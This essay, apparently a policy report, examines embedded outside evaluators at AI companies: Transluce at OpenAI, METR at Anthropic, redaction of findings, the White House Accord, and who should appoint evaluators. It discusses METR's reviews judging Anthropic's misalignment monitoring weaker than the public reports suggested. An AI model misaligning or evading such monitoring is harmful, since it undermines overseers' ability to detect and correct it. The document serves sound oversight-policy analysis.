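An evaluator that disagrees with OpenAI can escalate the dispute. Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models.

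This is the strongest protection in the agreement, because at least one body outside management will see the evidence that the public can't. Its members can ask why a finding led to no change. But the committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is evaluating, and if it sides with management, Transluce can publish only what the agreement allows.

### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

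The pilots fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. She also said that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

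Lack of access to Slack limits evaluators considerably, because they can only request documents they know exist. Reading a training team's daily conversations could alert them to engineers' concerns that nobody has written up. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns with the industry. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme's work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

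Charnock and colleagues want broader access, but they describe several drawbacks that make this caution understandable. Messaging channels mix safety discussions with personal information and business plans. A court could order the disclosure of documents shared with outsiders. Evaluators also take up the time of engineers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, vetting, activity logs and limits on what evaluators can take away, which would let a company open more of its records without losing control of copies.

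OpenAI's case would be stronger if it had presented the pilots as a first step towards Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention the pledge and described the pilots as meeting OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. They haven't settled the details, but that second agreement will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions than the first.

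### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, at least with METR. Amodei promised evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems.

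METR's longest stay at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. That makes roughly 28 person-weeks, about a quarter of Apollo's planned time at OpenAI. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It is unclear how much of the ongoing presence Amodei promised has followed.

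A permanent team would have several advantages over repeated visits. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a finding can soon be out of date. A permanent team can check whether the company fixed a fault and whether the fix still works after the next change. Companies that arrange visits one at a time may also invite evaluators mainly when they expect favourable results. But evaluators who share an office with company staff for years may become too friendly with them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company review the findings periodically.

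Google's arrangements seem to be more traditional. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported the idea of embedded evaluators in September, but it is unclear whether the company has any. Apollo tested Gemini 4 Argon in October as an outside evaluator. AVERI's audit of Google DeepMind, which used a closed computing environment, went deeper than an ordinary test but didn't give the auditors unrestricted access to the company.

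### What the withheld evidence changed

Anthropic publishes one version of its risk reports and keeps a fuller one private. METR has read both, so its reviews offer a rare chance to see whether the omitted material matters.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Three METR researchers reviewed the private version of the report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied on the document alone, without the access that METR's embedded team had. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"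 and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The private version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't change the main conclusion that the risk was low, but they changed the reasons for believing it, and those reasons affect whether it will hold for the next model. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, every improvement makes the conclusion less reliable.

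METR's embedded team published its own results on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the team share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

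Some differences between the public and private reports were in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was accelerating its research. Publicly, the company said AI was accelerating the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was.

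In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have reached that judgement with much confidence from the public version alone.

Anthropic's legal rights were a poor predictor of how much it redacted. It could have vetoed the October review, yet it made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it heavily. The subject probably explains the difference, since evidence about the speed of research is more useful to a competitor than criticism of a safety argument. Redaction is likely to be heaviest where AI companies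 compete hardest, which is also where the public most needs to know how fast research is moving.

### The White House Accord

Individual chief executives made the September pledges. On 29 September six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord, which made outside review a joint commitment. Under a timetable agreed in December, the signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors and until 31 January 2027 to put internal standards in place.

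Each company hires its auditor first and then has another month to finish the standards, whereas an auditor normally checks a company against a standard that already exists, preferably one that somebody else wrote. This order could be useful if the auditors help to make the standards strict and checkable. But an auditor who helps to write a standard may later be reluctant to admit that it was too weak.

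Neither deadline covers when an audit must end, who will read it or what a company must do about a bad result. A signatory could meet both deadlines and still have nothing to show the public in the summer of 2027. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadlines would break no law and would risk only its reputation and the displeasure of the White House.

Even under the Illinois law that makes annual audits compulsory, the developer hires the auditor and can choose the one it prefers.

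### Who should choose the evaluator?

A company can get a flattering report from an honest evaluator by choosing which one to hire. Suppose five competent and honest evaluators would rate the same safeguard at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, because the evidence is ambiguous. Their average is 5.2. If the company hires the one whose past reports were the mildest, the published rating will probably be 8. This bias remains even if the evaluator refuses payment. The company could reduce it by admitting several evaluators and letting them publish their disagreements, as the Forum asks. Having someone outside the company assign the evaluator could remove most of it.

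The best evidence on whether it matters who appoints and pays evaluators comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

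Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have held talks about it. Such a body could collect fees from all its members and assign evaluators to each of them, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was examining. It could also write one set of terms for access, redaction and escalation, which would spare small evaluators from negotiating with some of the world's richest companies. With reports from several labs, it could spot recurring weaknesses.

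There is a precedent in finance. American stockbrokers fund their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine them or expel them from the business. If it couldn't expel them, it could only make recommendations. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises the regulator, because otherwise the brokers could weaken the rules whenever they became inconvenient.

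The obvious objection is *capture*, in which an industry gains control of those meant to regulate it. Three companies that pay most of a standards body's bills could choose a friendly board, threaten to leave after a harsh report, or write rules that are cheap for them to follow but expensive for a new competitor. The FTC's chairman had already voiced a similar suspicion about the companies' requests for regulation. Competitors who agree on common rules also have to consider antitrust law.

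Careful design would reduce these dangers but not remove them. The law could require members to pay, so that they couldn't withdraw their money in protest. People from outside the industry could hold most of the board seats, and fees could rise with revenue, so that a start-up paid little. Even without these protections, an industry body would improve on the present arrangement in that companies would no longer appoint their own evaluators. But it could also be worse, because if the industry captured the one body that all the companies relied on, no independent evaluator would be left to contradict it.

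A public regulator can enter a company without its permission, demand documents, punish lies and protect employees who speak to it. No private body can give itself these powers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest dismissals expose the risks of leaving oversight to the companies. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, bank supervision, supports the same conclusion because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave.

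Regulators have weaknesses too. They may struggle to hire people whom AI companies would pay many times more, and recent changes at CAISSI suggest how quickly politicians can take control of a testing centre. However, private evaluators could do most of the technical work while government officials set the minimum terms, read the unredacted reports and dealt with companies that ignored them. Charnock and colleagues similarly want companies to begin with voluntary assessments now, with serious unresolved concerns going to a government body as the practice matures.

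### Do the evaluators think too much alike?

Some critics doubt that better contracts would help, because they distrust the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from such work.

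Bak-Coleman's criticism of the Forum, described earlier, is broader. If evaluators, their donors and many of the labs' safety staff belong to the same movement, they may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. Agreement among five organisations would then be little stronger as evidence than the judgement of one.

METR's recent record partly answers the concern that evaluators will go easy on companies they are close to. It called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. Friendly relations may even have helped METR get the access it needed to make these criticisms. Charnock and colleagues add that very few people have the necessary skills, so a rule excluding everyone with a connection to an AI company would leave almost nobody to do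 the work. They prefer disclosure of conflicts of interest and a *cooling-off period*, during which evaluators can't take a job with the company they assessed or a competitor. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover both measures.

These replies answer the charge of softness better than the charge of shared ideology. People who worry a great deal about AI escaping human control have no reason to be gentle with a lab on that subject, but they are more likely to neglect other subjects. All four of OpenAI's pilots concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None is mainly about how chatbots affect distressed teenagers, for example, although Transluce also studies child safety. OpenAI chose the topics as well as the evaluators, so the evaluators' outlook isn't the only explanation for this narrow range.

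The Forum's letter has support from well beyond one movement. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. But signing a letter is much less work than spending months evaluating a company from inside its offices, and few organisations outside the present group have staff trained to do that. A standards body or regulator that assigned evaluators could pair an experienced team with newcomers from consumer protection, medicine or bank supervision. Mixed teams would be slower at first, but the newcomers would ask questions the regulars had stopped asking, and some could lead the next assessment.
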